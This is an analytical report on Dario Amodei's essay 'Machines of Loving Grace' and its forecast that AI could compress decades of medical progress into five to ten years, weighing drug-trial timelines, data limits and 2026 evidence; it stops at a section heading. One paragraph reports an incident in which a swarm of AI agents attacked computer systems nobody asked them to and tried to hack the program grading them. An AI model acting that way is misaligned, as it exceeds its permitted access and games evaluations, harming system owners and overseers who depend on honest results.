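# Dario Amodei's "Machines of Loving Grace" and its forecast of a compressed 21st century

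## What does the essay predict, and on what conditions?

*Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, describes what the world could look like five to ten years after the arrival of what he calls "powerful AI", if everything goes well. Its best-known forecast, about medicine, is that 50 to 100 years of progress in biology would fit into those five to ten years, which Amodei calls the "compressed 21st century". The essay also covers mental health, poverty, government and work, mostly with less confidence.

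Amodei trained as a biophysicist. Before he moved to AI, he measured proteins by mass spectrometry and built probes for studying small groups of neurons, so the medical parts of the essay cover fields he has worked in. He calls himself "an informed amateur" on economic development. He admits that he used no rigorous method to produce his list of medical predictions and suggests that a group of experts write a better version.

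By 2024 Amodei had spent years talking about the dangers of AI, and some people took him for a "doomer". The essay opens with his reasons for saying so little about the benefits. He argues that market forces will deliver many of them anyway, while the risks depend on what people do now. He also thinks company leaders who praise their own technology can sound like propagandists, and he dislikes the ones who talk like prophets. Finally, he thinks a science-fiction tone makes people take the subject less seriously. He still wrote the essay because he thinks people need hope as well as fear to motivate them. Some early reception was warm, with Fast Company (2024) recommending him as more concrete than either the doomers or the industry's "showmen".

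### Powerful AI and the five-to-ten-year clock

The whole forecast hangs on one definition, because the clock starts when an AI first meets it. Amodei avoids the more common term AGI (artificial general intelligence), which he finds imprecise and overhyped. Powerful AI, as Amodei defines it, has these properties:

- It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, such as biology, programming, mathematics and writing. It can prove unsolved theorems, write extremely good novels and build difficult software from scratch.
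- It can do whatever a person working remotely can do, including using the internet, ordering materials and directing experiments, and it does all this better than the most capable humans.
- It works by itself on tasks that take hours, days or weeks, and asks for clarification when it needs to.
- It has no body, but it can operate robots and laboratory equipment through a computer.
- The computers that trained it can run millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, though the physical world may slow them down.
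- The copies can work on separate tasks or collaborate as people do.

His summary is a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

An AI must have all of these properties at once, so a model that proves theorems but can't run a week-long laboratory project falls short. Amodei doesn't fully list the "relevant fields" or propose a test, so two reasonable people could date the start of the forecast period to different years.

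Amodei wrote that powerful AI "could come as early as 2026" but could also take much longer. He then set the question aside and assumed it would come reasonably soon. If it arrived in 2026, the five to ten years would end between 2031 and 2036. That matches a later passage in which he imagines the medical list complete "7-12 years from now", which from October 2024 means late 2031 to late 2036. He says this corresponds to an aggressive timeline for AI. If powerful AI arrived in 2030, the same predictions would be due between 2035 and 2040.

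The other condition is that things go right. Amodei describes a good outcome he thinks is possible, and he says reaching it will take a huge effort from many people. *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), his later essay on risks, describes the earlier one as a dream of a civilization that had already dealt with the dangers.

These conditions make the forecast hard to refute. Its deadlines count from the arrival of powerful AI, so none can be missed before then. If a war or the misuse of AI intervenes, Amodei can fairly reply that he made no prediction about that case. The medical claims can be tested once people agree on when powerful AI arrived. The political claims depend so much on government decisions that their failure would be weak evidence that he misjudged the technology.

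### The predictions, from most to least confident

Biology and medicine get the most detailed predictions. All of them are for the five to ten years after powerful AI arrives.

| Subject | What Amodei expects | What he holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Infectious disease | Reliable prevention and treatment of nearly all natural infections | Worldwide eradication also depends on poverty and inequality |
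| Cancer | Deaths and new cases could both fall by 95% or more | Some rare, difficult cancers may persist |
| Genetic disease | Embryo screening prevents most of it, and a successor to the gene-editing tool CRISPR may cure most of it in living people | Conditions that affect cells all over the body may be the last to go |
| Alzheimer's disease | Prevention, perhaps by fairly simple means | Existing damage may be very hard to reverse |
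| Heart disease, diabetes, obesity, autoimmune disease | Better treatment for most of them | He sets no target figure |
| Lifespan | A doubling, to about 150 years | Living as long as one wants may be biologically impossible |
| Mental illness | Probable cures for most of it, including depression, schizophrenia and addiction | Conditions rooted in brain structure, such as psychopathy, may be harder |

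Amodei gets several of his figures by extending past trends. Cancer death rates have fallen by about 2% a year, and he infers that ordinary human science would eliminate most cancer within the century. A steady 2% annual fall would cut the death rate by about 87% in 100 years, which supports "most" but not 95%, a reduction that would take nearly 150 years. For lifespan, he notes that life expectancy rose from about 40 to about 75 in the 20th century and calls another doubling "on trend". That comparison is weaker because the earlier gain came mostly from preventing early deaths, especially in childhood, and, as he acknowledges, slowing ageing itself would need different methods.

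Beyond curing disease, Amodei predicts "biological freedom", in which people fully control their weight, appearance, reproduction and other bodily processes, and everyone can choose what they want to become. He also expects ordinary mental troubles such as poor focus or a quick temper to become treatable, and thinks moments of joy, insight or deep calm could fill more of people's lives. He thinks mind uploading (copying a brain into software) is almost certainly possible in principle, but does not expect it within the forecast's five to ten years.

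Amodei gives no probabilities, but he is more sure of some predictions than others. He is about as confident about neuroscience as about the rest of biology, since he thinks the same reasoning applies to both. He says he is less confident about poverty, because economies depend on human behaviour and institutions, which extra intelligence can't simply override. Within that area, he is most hopeful about health. He thinks it reasonable that perhaps 50% of AI's health benefits will reach even the poorest countries within the window, and he suggests that the developing world could become healthier than rich countries are today. He calls economic growth of 20% a year in developing countries a "dream scenario" and stresses that it won't happen by default.

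Amodei's confidence drops again when he turns to government. He sees no strong reason to think AI naturally favours democracy or peace, and he worries that it will improve propaganda and surveillance. So he mostly offers a plan, the "entente strategy", in which a coalition of democracies gains a lead in powerful AI and shares the benefits with countries that join it. He also has ideas for fairer courts and better public services, but he calls these ideas somewhat vague and possibly "unrealistically utopian".

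Amodei raises more questions about work than he makes predictions. He expects people to stay economically useful for a while even after powerful AI arrives, but he expects today's economic arrangements to stop making sense in the long run. He doesn't know what should replace them, though he thinks a universal basic income might be a small part of the answer. He says this part of the essay is short because of "a lack of clear answers".

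### What changed when he repeated the forecast in 2026

Amodei returned to the subject several times in 2026, and his wording changed. In January he repeated the definition of powerful AI almost word for word and wrote that it might be only one or two years away, or considerably further off. The forecast still depended on both conditions. If powerful AI arrived in 2027, the earliest date on that estimate, the predicted medical advances would be expected from 2032. If it took the full two years, the deadline would be 2038.

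In August, Amodei was more defensive in a long post on X, where he answered critics who had blamed him for the public's gloom about AI. According to Ma (2026), in *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust*, he pointed out that his essays cover both the risks and the benefits, and he blamed a general distrust of companies and governments. But he conceded, in a passage Willison (2026) reproduces, that the most accurate criticism of AI companies, including his own, is that "we haven't yet delivered on our big promises to benefit the world." He added that the claim that AI will cure cancer had become a cliché that most people think is deceptive, and that only "actually curing cancer" would win back trust. Ma also reports that he spoke of "early glimmers" in biology and vowed to avoid empty promises until there were real accomplishments.

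He repeated the claim within weeks. In September, as Anthropic publicised a possible new gene-editing mechanism that Claude had found, he said AI could help cure most diseases within five to ten years (Mion, 2026, *Anthropic CEO says AI could cure most major diseases within next decade*).

The version of the forecast that drew the most attention came on November 10, in a video of about 42 minutes that Anthropic made for investors before its initial public offering. In a passage quoted in *Can AI cure cancer?* (Constantin, 2026), Amodei named cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness and said they would be "relics of the past" in "less than a decade". His next sentence began "if we do this right", which states one of the forecast's two conditions. The quoted passage does not include the other, that powerful AI must arrive first.

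Less than a decade from November 2026 means before late 2036, which is also when the 2024 essay's aggressive timeline ends. But the essay made that date conditional on AI arriving very early, while in the video it sounds like the plain expectation. EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Could Make Four Diseases Less Intractable* (2026) notes that the essay predicted prevention for Alzheimer's and better treatment for heart disease, while the video predicted a single outcome for all four diseases.

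A charitable reading is that the missing condition makes little difference to Amodei because he believes powerful AI is already here or about to be. His language was also sweeping in 2024, when he hoped that today's children would grow up to think of disease the way people now think of smallpox. Still, an investor who had never read the essay would have heard something much closer to a promise.

*Dario Amodei's "Age of Miracles" Is a Death Trap* (Torres, 2026) quotes another recent video in which Amodei was vaguer, saying "five years, ten years, fifteen years, I don't know exactly", which stretches the outer date to 2041. This suggests that he meant "less than a decade" loosely, not as a revised estimate. Anthropic's letter to investors was also more careful. Constantin quotes the company's seven founders as writing that AI would speed up medicine, "potentially curing" major diseases.

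### Promotion and transhumanism

The investor video revived the suspicion that the forecast is advertising. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of the AI industry, compared its medical claims to those of Elizabeth Holmes, who went to prison for defrauding investors in her blood-testing company. In *Eli Lilly CEO becomes latest to push back*, Marcus (2026) called the idea of curing mental illness that quickly "absolute fantasy". The biotech executive Rami Elghandour said that making such claims in a pitch for shares reeked of desperation, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei uses IPO pitch to promise AI will eliminate cancer* (2026).

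Amodei anticipated this objection. In the 2024 essay he warned that AI companies can come across as propagandists, and wrote that it is bad for the soul to spend too much time "talking your book", which is finance slang for praising what you already own. The best reply on his behalf is that he published the forecast two years before the share sale and hedged it more than a salesman would want. He also has a personal reason to care. *At Anthropic's $81 Billion Nasdaq Debut, Dario Amodei Spoke About His Father* (Singh, 2026) reports that on the day the shares began trading, he spoke about a treatment that came too late for his father. The comparison with Holmes is also a poor fit, because Holmes lied about what a machine could already do, while Amodei is predicting the future.

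None of that quite excuses the video. People can sincerely believe a claim and still use it to sell something, and the claim's conditions matter most when the listener is deciding whether to buy. The video was a mistake by the standard Amodei set in August, that results should come before promises. That doesn't settle whether the forecast is right, which depends on the biology.

Émile Torres, a philosopher who writes about the ideologies of the AI industry, makes a different accusation, that curing disease is a front for replacing human beings with a "posthuman" successor. Torres considers Amodei a transhumanist, someone who wants to use technology to take people beyond their biological limits, and calls the talk of cures a marketing strategy. Torres also treats "biological freedom" as a more palatable name for "morphological freedom", an older transhumanist term for a right to transform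 oneself radically.

Torres has a point that the essay's goals are transhumanist. A 150-year lifespan, bodies remade at will and improved cognition fit any ordinary definition of the term, and Amodei concedes that not everyone will share the values in his vision. The claim that he conceals these goals is much weaker, because he published them under his own name, in the same list as the cures. *Anthropic CEO阿莫代伊预言* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes an interview with CBS's *60 Minutes* in which he also raised the doubled lifespan. He presents biological freedom as each person's choice, and nothing in the essay calls for replacing humanity. Someone could want every cure and reject the enhancements, though the research that slows ageing may serve both.

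## Why would AI speed up biology tenfold, and does the argument hold?

Amodei's forecast can come true only if researchers make biology's big discoveries at least ten times as fast and those discoveries reach patients within a few years. His case for faster discovery is plausible, although he offers little evidence for the figure of ten. His case for getting treatments to patients sooner relies on clinical trials shrinking to about a year, which looks unlikely for most of the diseases he names.

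### From intelligence to a tenfold speed-up

Economists use "marginal returns" for what a bit more of something, such as labour or land, adds when everything else stays the same. More pilots don't help an air force that has run out of planes. Amodei wants people to ask the same question about intelligence: how much does being smarter help with a given task, and how soon? He lists five things that can hold a task back however clever the AI is:

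- The outside world is slow. Cells grow at their own pace, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
- Data may be missing. Particle physicists have plenty of theories and too few measurements to choose between them.
- Some systems are so complex or chaotic that even a huge increase in computing power helps people predict only slightly further ahead.
- Laws, habits and governments constrain what anyone can do, and a well-behaved AI would respect many of those constraints.
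- Physical laws, such as the speed of light, set absolute limits.

He expects all these limits except the physical laws to loosen over time. For example, an AI might invent a cell test that replaces an animal experiment, or help improve the clinical trial system. He also thinks the limits will restrain an AI that builds even smarter AIs, because extra intelligence adds less and less once other factors limit progress.

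Intelligence itself may have a ceiling. A series of tweets quoted on the blog Noahpinion compares raising it to making a ball rounder, where further work adds little once the ball is nearly a perfect sphere. That may be right, but according to the same tweets, machines have other advantages, such as speed and unlimited memory. The forecast depends on these advantages as well as on intelligence, since it assumes millions of fast copies of the AI.

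Amodei thinks the main obstacles in biology are slow experiments, poor data and complexity, and that new tools can overcome them. He estimates that about one major discovery a year drives more than half of progress in the field. His examples include CRISPR, genome sequencing, mRNA vaccines and CAR-T, a therapy that reprograms a patient's immune cells to attack cancer. He believes such discoveries would happen at least ten times as often if there were many more talented researchers.

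Amodei gives three reasons for thinking that talent limits the rate of these discoveries. A tiny number of researchers make them, often the same people repeatedly, which suggests skill more than luck. Many could have come years earlier. Biologists knew of CRISPR in bacteria in the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise it could edit genes. And successful projects were often scrappy efforts or afterthoughts rather than massively funded programmes.

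These reasons suggest that biology wastes good ideas, but a lack of cleverness explains only some of the waste. Researchers who have made one breakthrough get more money and better laboratories for the next. The inventor of mRNA vaccines, one of Amodei's examples, already had the idea and struggled for years to win support for it. Biologists recognised CRISPR as an immune defence only in the 2000s, partly because they had too few virus genomes to compare it with before then. An AI could still pursue ideas that funders ignore, so his point has some force. But none of this shows how large the speedup would be, and Amodei calls the tenfold figure a guess.

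Amodei limits his forecast to a tenfold speedup because some discoveries have to come before others can start (serial dependence), and each experiment takes a certain time however many others run beside it (latency). He believes most major discoveries are independent, so he thinks AI could work on hundreds at once. He is open to 1,000 years of progress in five to ten years, but very sceptical of 100 years in one, because too many experiments would have to work the first time.

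His estimate also leaves up to half of biology's progress to other sources. If that half didn't speed up at all and the two halves simply added together, biology would still move 5.5 times as fast. That would give 55 years of progress in ten, just enough for the low end of his forecast. But a discovery doesn't help patients until someone turns it into a treatment. Researchers showed in 2012 that CRISPR could cut chosen stretches of DNA, but regulators didn't approve a treatment based on it until late 2023. That treatment was for sickle cell disease, whose genetic cause biologists had known for decades.

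### How long a drug takes

Suppose a drug takes five years to discover and seven to test in people. Real drugs vary, but Shrivastav's *AI To End Cancer, Alzheimer's & Heart Disease?* (2026) puts the whole cycle at 10 to 12 years. The table shows what happens when AI speeds up one stage or both. A "round" runs from an idea to a fully tested drug, after which researchers can start again with what they learned.

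| Case | Discovery | Human testing | Total | Speed-up | Full rounds in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 5 years | 7 years | 12 years | none | 0 |
| Discovery ten times as fast | 0.5 years | 7 years | 7.5 years | 1.6 times | 1 |
| Instant discovery | 0 | 7 years | 7 years | 1.7 times | 1 |
| Fast discovery, three-year trials | 0.5 years | 3 years | 3.5 years | 3.4 times | 2 |
| Fast discovery, one-year trials | 0.5 years | 1 year | 1.5 years | 8 times | 6 |

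If trials take seven years, using AI to speed up discovery can make the whole process at most 1.7 times as fast. A company that starts 100 projects together could have 100 drugs after 7.5 years, but each drug would still take 7.5 years, and the company couldn't use the final results from one to design the other 99. Scientists can test all the plausible causes of a disease at once if they can list them in advance, but if they have to learn from each failure what to try next, ten years is only enough for one attempt.

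Amodei says medicine will need "a few tries". Three full rounds in ten years would leave a little under three years for each trial, and three in five years would leave about 14 months, so the fast end of his forecast more or less requires the one-year trial. But researchers learn from early human results long before regulators approve a drug, so real rounds could be somewhat shorter than in the table.

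Amodei thinks a year is possible because he attributes slow trials largely to drugs that barely work. The average cancer drug adds a few months of life and has serious side effects, so researchers need huge studies to measure the benefit. He is right about the statistics. The number of patients a trial needs falls with the square of the drug's effect, so a drug with ten times the effect needs roughly a hundredth of the patients. Regulators also move faster when a drug clearly works. They cleared the mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months, and Amodei thinks they should arguably have done it in two.

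But smaller trials aren't always shorter. Asimov Press' *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* points out that even with better drugs, trial staff still have to recruit patients, satisfy unclear rules and ship fragile vials to hospitals. Ruxandra Teslo, a scientist who writes about drug development, raises a harder problem in *Why AI won't cure cancer anytime soon*, an August 2026 article in Transformer. To find out whether a treatment keeps patients free of cancer for five years, researchers have to wait five years. The COVID vaccine trials avoided this kind of wait because the virus was spreading so widely that enough unvaccinated volunteers fell ill within months.

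The wait therefore depends on how quickly a disease progresses without treatment. If a cancer usually kills within a year, a trial could show in about a year that a drug stops it. Prevention takes far longer to test, since a trial can't show that a drug prevents Alzheimer's until people who didn't take the drug start to develop the disease. Several of Amodei's boldest predictions involve prevention: 95% fewer new cancers, preventing Alzheimer's, and slowing ageing. Amodei acknowledges in the essay that studies of long-term outcomes can take decades.

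He hopes AI will produce better cell and animal models, or even simulations, so that researchers can predict a drug's effects in people and need fewer trials. He also wants different rules, and wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) that regulators should prepare for "interventions that work really well out of the blue" and avoid excessive scepticism about them. He and Teslo both want better endpoints, such as a biomarker (a measurable sign of disease, for example in the blood) that researchers can check without waiting for patients to die. But Transformer notes that validating those biomarkers would require data from human trials run at today's pace.

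Regulators would need a long record of success before they trusted an AI enough to treat the final trials of its drugs as a formality, and building that record would take slow trials too. Asimov Press calls it tempting to argue that trials might reach that point if AI-designed drugs almost always worked. That could happen eventually, but it is hard to see it happening early enough to deliver most of the cures within ten years.

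Drug makers and doctors made the same point in response to the November 2026 investor video. David Ricks, who runs the drug company Eli Lilly, wrote that "randomized human proof is the long pole in the tent", in a post that Marcus reproduces. The cardiologist Eric Topol, who described himself as very optimistic about AI and health, called curing all the diseases in ten years impossible. Constantin reports that Karl Lauterbach, a doctor and Germany's former health minister, also called it impossible. They were responding to a claim about the next ten years, whereas the essay's forecast runs from the arrival of powerful AI, but starting later doesn't make trials any shorter.

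The best-known scientist on the other side is Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind and shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, its system for predicting the shapes of proteins. Ramesh (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO predicts AI could help cure major diseases within 10 years* that Hassabis suggested AI could cut the ten years it takes to develop a drug to months or even weeks. Shrivastav reports this as a claim about drug discovery only, which would still leave seven years of testing in the example above. If all of development took weeks, there would be almost no time to test the drug in people. Hassabis acknowledged that researchers must also show that a compound works and is safe.

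### Missing data and human hands

AlphaFold is also Amodei's proof of principle, because it solved a problem that had resisted decades of physics modelling. Transformer takes a different lesson. AlphaFold learned from the Protein Data Bank, a huge, clean collection of protein structures measured over decades, and scientists already knew how to check its answers. Cancer, which is more than 200 diseases affecting different cells and organs, has no such collection. Measuring what is in a cell usually kills it, so researchers can't follow the same tumour cells as they evolve, and a culture in a dish leaves out the rest of the body.

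Biologists can't reliably predict the results of even simple experiments. *Levers for Biological Progress* (2024), by Niko McCarty, a founding editor of Asimov Press, gives the example of moving a plant gene into *E. coli*, the most widely studied microbe. Nobody knows whether the bacterium will make a working protein until someone tries it. When scientists deleted one important gene in mice, about 40% of the animals died as newborns and the rest appeared normal. McCarty doubts that biologists could use a superintelligence to its full potential today, because they lack the data. Eli Lilly's CEO, David Ricks, has similarly suggested that people may understand only about 10% of biology, according to DeepTech深科技's *礼来CEO：AI制药路还很长，人类可能只掌握10%的生物学知识* (2026).

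Amodei expected this complaint. He says powerful AI would be a "virtual biologist" that designs experiments, invents instruments and directs robots or people, so it would collect the missing data itself. This is a good answer to critics who judge the forecast by current software. Jeff Leiden, executive chairman of Vertex Pharmaceuticals, dismissed claims of rapid cures as "complete BS". Ramesh reports that Vertex had evaluated about 50 AI firms using a database of 10,000 compounds, and none had produced a working drug on its own. Those results are a fair criticism of the firms' tools, but weak evidence about an AI that could run a whole laboratory.

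A virtual biologist would still need people or robots to run its experiments. Jacob Kimmel, who runs the longevity company NewLimit, told Transformer that robots struggle with laboratory work and that engineers can't yet reproduce anything like the human hand. Until they can, millions of AI copies would have to share the people already in laboratories, and McCarty counts only a little over 500,000 life-science researchers in the United States. He still thinks many experiments could go faster. One salt-marsh bacterium divides every 9.4 minutes, compared with about 20 for *E. coli*, and growing cells twice as fast could save a day or two on routine work with DNA. But a study of how long monkeys live has to last as long as the monkeys do.

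A tenfold speed-up is easiest to believe for research on molecules and cells, where experiments take days and an AI could plan thousands of them. It is much harder to believe for research on diseases that develop over decades in a whole body, which include most of the diseases on Amodei's list.

### Cancer deaths and a 150-year life

Amodei extends past trends in cancer and lifespan, but neither trend reaches his target. For cancer, he describes the "elimination of most cancer", with a 95% reduction, as possible. At the past rate of 2% a year, cancer deaths would take about 148 years to fall that far. If 50 to 100 years of that progress happened in five to ten, deaths would fall by 64% to 87%. Even a 64% fall would be extraordinary, but a 95% cut would take about 15 years at that pace. To reach it in ten years, deaths would have to fall by 26% every year. Some of the past decline also came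 from people giving up smoking, which better biology can't speed up.

The lifespan trend is weaker still, because rich countries now have few childhood deaths left to prevent. In *Implausibility of radical life extension in humans in the twenty-first century*, published in Nature Aging the same month as the essay, S. Jay Olshansky and colleagues studied some of the world's longest-lived populations. They found that gains in life expectancy had slowed since 1990, and thought it unlikely that more than 15% of women and 5% of men would live to 100 unless treatments markedly slowed ageing. Amodei expects AI to find such treatments. The results undermine his appeal to the trend, but they don't rule out that possibility.

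Amodei defends the trend in a footnote, arguing that smooth trends in complex things always combine very different advances. That is a reason to keep an open mind, but it doesn't identify the next advance. His biological evidence is that some drugs extend the maximum lifespan of rats by 25% to 50%, and that some turtles live 200 years. Even if the rat result carried over fully to people, it would extend a 75-year life to only 94 to 112 years. The turtles show that an animal can live 200 years, but not how to change a human body so that it can too.

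He also admits that scientists might double the human lifespan and not know it by the end of the ten years. They could hardly know so soon, because a 70-year-old who took a life-extending drug in 2036 wouldn't turn 150 until 2116. This is why he thinks a reliable biomarker of ageing may be the most important thing to find. Researchers would then have to trust that marker to predict lifespans that no one has reached.

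### Mental illness

Amodei applies the same reasoning to the brain. He guesses that scientists would cure or prevent most mental illness within 100 years without AI, and that they could therefore do it in five to ten years with AI. He expects progress by four routes:

- AI could help invent drugs that act on brain chemistry, and find the genes that contribute to mental illness.
- Better tools could measure and control individual neurons. Optogenetics, for example, makes neurons fire by shining light on them.
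- Neuroscientists could borrow ideas from AI research. Artificial networks are much easier to experiment on than brains, and Amodei cites a mechanism that researchers found first in AI systems and later in mice.
- AI could improve behavioural treatments and help patients stick to them, perhaps as a personal coach.

The weak point is the assumption about the next 100 years. For cancer, Amodei extends a falling death rate, but he offers no similar trend for depression or schizophrenia, and he says he is not an expert in psychiatric disease. Thomas Insel, a psychiatrist who led the US National Institute of Mental Health for 13 years, told Wired in 2017 that research costing about $20 billion had not "moved the needle" on suicide, hospital stays or recovery. If patients' outcomes have barely improved, doing the same research ten times faster won't cure them.

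Slow trials are less of a problem in psychiatry. A depression trial often lasts only a couple of months, because patients can soon say whether they feel better, so researchers could run many in succession within ten years. But psychiatrists still diagnose mental illnesses mainly from symptoms, without a blood test or scan to confirm them, and mice can't report symptoms such as hearing voices. Tools that read and control neurons might eventually reveal the causes, but many of them require surgery or genetic changes that doctors can't readily try on people. Better therapy and an AI coach face fewer barriers and could help many patients sooner, though helping someone live with schizophrenia is a much smaller achievement than curing it.

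## Has powerful AI arrived, and is medicine moving faster?

The AI of December 2026 falls short of Amodei's definition of powerful AI, although in mathematics it already does what he described. So the five to ten years in his forecast probably haven't started. AI is speeding up some early steps of drug development, in a few cases by a great deal. There is much less evidence that it is shortening human trials, and national health statistics show no effect so far.

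### How close today's AI comes to the definition

The essay's first example of superhuman intelligence is proving unsolved theorems. On November 20, 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. A day later, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct, after dozens of people had compiled the code and several independent programs had checked it. In *AI #196*, Mowshowitz (2026) credits the proof to Claude and Alpöge together and reports that Anthropic then used Claude to cut it to 76,000 lines.

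AI is much weaker at ordinary remote work. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as the human professional did. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (2025), the best agent scored 2.5%. Thirteen months later, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, which still fell short of the freelancer on most projects.

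The research group Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own work. It reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) that none met its staff standard on any task. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings, weaknesses that would hamper Amodei's "virtual biologist".

The definition is stricter than either test because it requires AI to surpass the most capable humans at every kind of remote work. Much freelance work, such as video editing, hardly matters for curing cancer, so AI could transform biology some time before it meets the full definition.

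AI meets the other requirements only in part. Claude has worked almost unaided for about a month on designing antibodies, which meets the requirement for tasks lasting weeks, at least in one narrow job. But the definition also requires AI to work as a smart employee would. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes an incident involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face, in which a swarm of agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program grading them. The agents collaborated very well, as the definition requires, but an employer would not accept this behavior. The last requirement is running millions of copies, and Amodei expected large enough computing clusters for that by about 2027.

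Amodei doesn't seem to think powerful AI is here yet. In June 2026 he wrote that it was likely if AI kept improving with computing power for "only a year or two longer". In September he said progress had become drastically faster since about the summer, but he still described "critical levels of capability" as in the future. By November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) described AI as "surpassing human capabilities in domain after domain", which is not the same as saying that powerful AI has arrived.

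Someone who thinks the Riemann proof is enough to count as powerful AI would date its arrival to late 2026 and expect the cures between late 2031 and late 2036. Amodei's June estimate puts the arrival between mid-2027 and mid-2028, so the cures would come between mid-2032 and mid-2038. A reader who requires AI to beat the best people at all remote work can't set a date yet.

Amodei is now also trying to delay powerful AI, the starting point of his forecast. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses new frontier models to improve future ones. Two weeks hardly matters to a ten-year forecast, though he said the wait could grow. The extra "year or two" he hopes the whole industry might gain by slowing down matters more. His September forecast of cures within five to ten years runs to 2036.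 If a slowdown moved powerful AI from 2028 to 2030, cures in 2036 would come only six years after its arrival, near the fast end of his forecast. He might well accept the delay, since the forecast also depends on handling AI's dangers.

### The CRISPR-like discovery

Anthropic now has a physical laboratory in the San Francisco Bay Area, its head of life sciences confirmed in Reuters' *Anthropic Quietly Sets Up Biology Lab As It Ramps AI Drug Program* (2026). Claude agents read and propose ideas there, and human scientists run the experiments. In September 2026, Anthropic announced the laboratory's first discovery, a repeating pattern around a known enzyme. About 950 agents found it in a 21-hour search of DNA databases. Anthropic compared it to the pattern that led to CRISPR.

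Some biologists were angry, and Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising coverage by MIT Technology Review, reports two objections. The biologist Lucas Harrington wrote that finding a strange cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and that the real discovery is working out what it does. CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026) reports that, as of early October, nobody knew what this one did. Mario Rodríguez Mestre of the University of Copenhagen objected that his team had already found the same pattern. He did not allege deliberate copying, but he had discussed his unpublished work with Claude and wondered whether Anthropic had learned from those conversations. Anthropic denies this and says that it doesn't train Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team can't see them.

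Harrington's objection matters more for the forecast. The new system is roughly where CRISPR was in the 1980s, decades before anyone thought of editing genes with it. If Anthropic's laboratory turned it into a working tool within two or three years, that would be real evidence of compression. By itself, the search shows that agents can cut some 200,000 candidates to a few worth exploring in less than a day. If Mestre is right, a good human team had already reached the same result without agents.

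Anthropic's October share prospectus made the finding sound further along. *Anthropic is not pitching Normal Technology* (Turner, 2026) quotes the passage, which listed "the discovery of a molecular machine" that might become a tool, "perhaps for gene editing". The passage hedges about the tool, but "machine" suggests a function that no one had yet shown.

Protein design offers stronger evidence, because a laboratory test quickly shows whether a design works. In Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026), Claude designed proteins to stick to 15 targets and succeeded with 14. This job has historically taken a specialist weeks or months per target. Between 22% and 35% of Claude's individual designs worked, compared with a typical 10% to 15%.

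### Anthropic's drug programmes

Anthropic's *Early progress on accelerating drug development with Claude* (2026) describes work with six organisations that develop medicines. The figures below come from 龙's *Anthropic全面杀入AI制药*, a summary on the Chinese financial site 华尔街见闻.

| Partner | Claude's task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Generate Biomedicines | Redesign CAR-T cells to attack solid tumours | One design was about 70% shorter than the standard version, and cells made about ten times as many receptors |
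| Divergence Labs | Design a food-allergy drug that pulls the antibody IgE off immune cells | About 35,000 designs in a month; in early screening 20 removed IgE, three of them better than the standard drug |
| BigHat Biosciences | Improve candidate molecules | The team tested about 1,010 variants in ten weeks, and the best bound more than ten times as strongly |
| Enveda | Check manufacturing documents | In 1,061 pages it found all 11 problems that human reviewers had found, plus seven they had missed |
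| The Column Group | Judge which drug targets are worth pursuing | 45 pairs of target and disease assessed |
| Bristol Myers Squibb | Help plan clinical trials | One prompt produced a first analysis that usually takes people days |

None of these results shows that a drug works in patients. Anthropic chose which results to publish, and no second team did the same work without Claude, so it is hard to say how much Claude contributed. The laboratory results are still impressive, especially the month of nearly autonomous design work.

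The paperwork may matter more than it seems. Human review time at Enveda fell from over 25 hours to under three, and Claude took four hours to draft a regulatory document that normally takes about three months. Documents are one of the few parts of drug development that intelligence alone can speed up, but it can't shorten the wait to see whether a patient gets better.

Anthropic has also started developing drugs itself. The Decoder's *Anthropic launches its own drug discovery programs to tackle diseases* reports that Anthropic is targeting diseases that drug companies consider unprofitable. In July 2026 it bought Mithril Medicine, whose only full-time employee, Cody Tranbarger, used Claude to coordinate 11 outside laboratories. He took a treatment for a rare childhood muscular dystrophy from an idea to its first mouse results in under 18 months. The treatment is an antibody that links muscle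 cells to the tissue around them.

Mice on the highest dose had about twice the grip strength of untreated mice, according to 字母榜's *只有一个人的制药公司，被Anthropic在IPO前收购了* (2026). Four of the eight untreated mice died during the study, compared with one in the highest-dose group. If both groups had eight mice, chance alone would produce a gap in deaths at least that large more than a quarter of the time, so the strength results are the better reason for hope.

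For Mithril, one person with Claude quickly did work that would once have needed a staff, but Anthropic expects to be ready for human trials at the end of 2028 at the earliest. Seven years of testing would then take the drug to late 2035, close to the end of the forecast's earliest window. Trials for rare diseases can be shorter, but this is one drug for one disease, and most drugs that enter trials fail.

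Drug company executives expect a smaller speed-up than Amodei does. The Decoder reports that Vas Narasimhan, who runs Novartis, thinks AI could cut drug development from 12 years to seven or eight and double the success rate from 8% to 16%. Development would then be 1.5 to 1.7 times as fast, and the same number of attempts would produce twice as many drugs. That would be very good for patients, but it is far less than a tenfold speed-up.

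### AI-designed drugs in human trials

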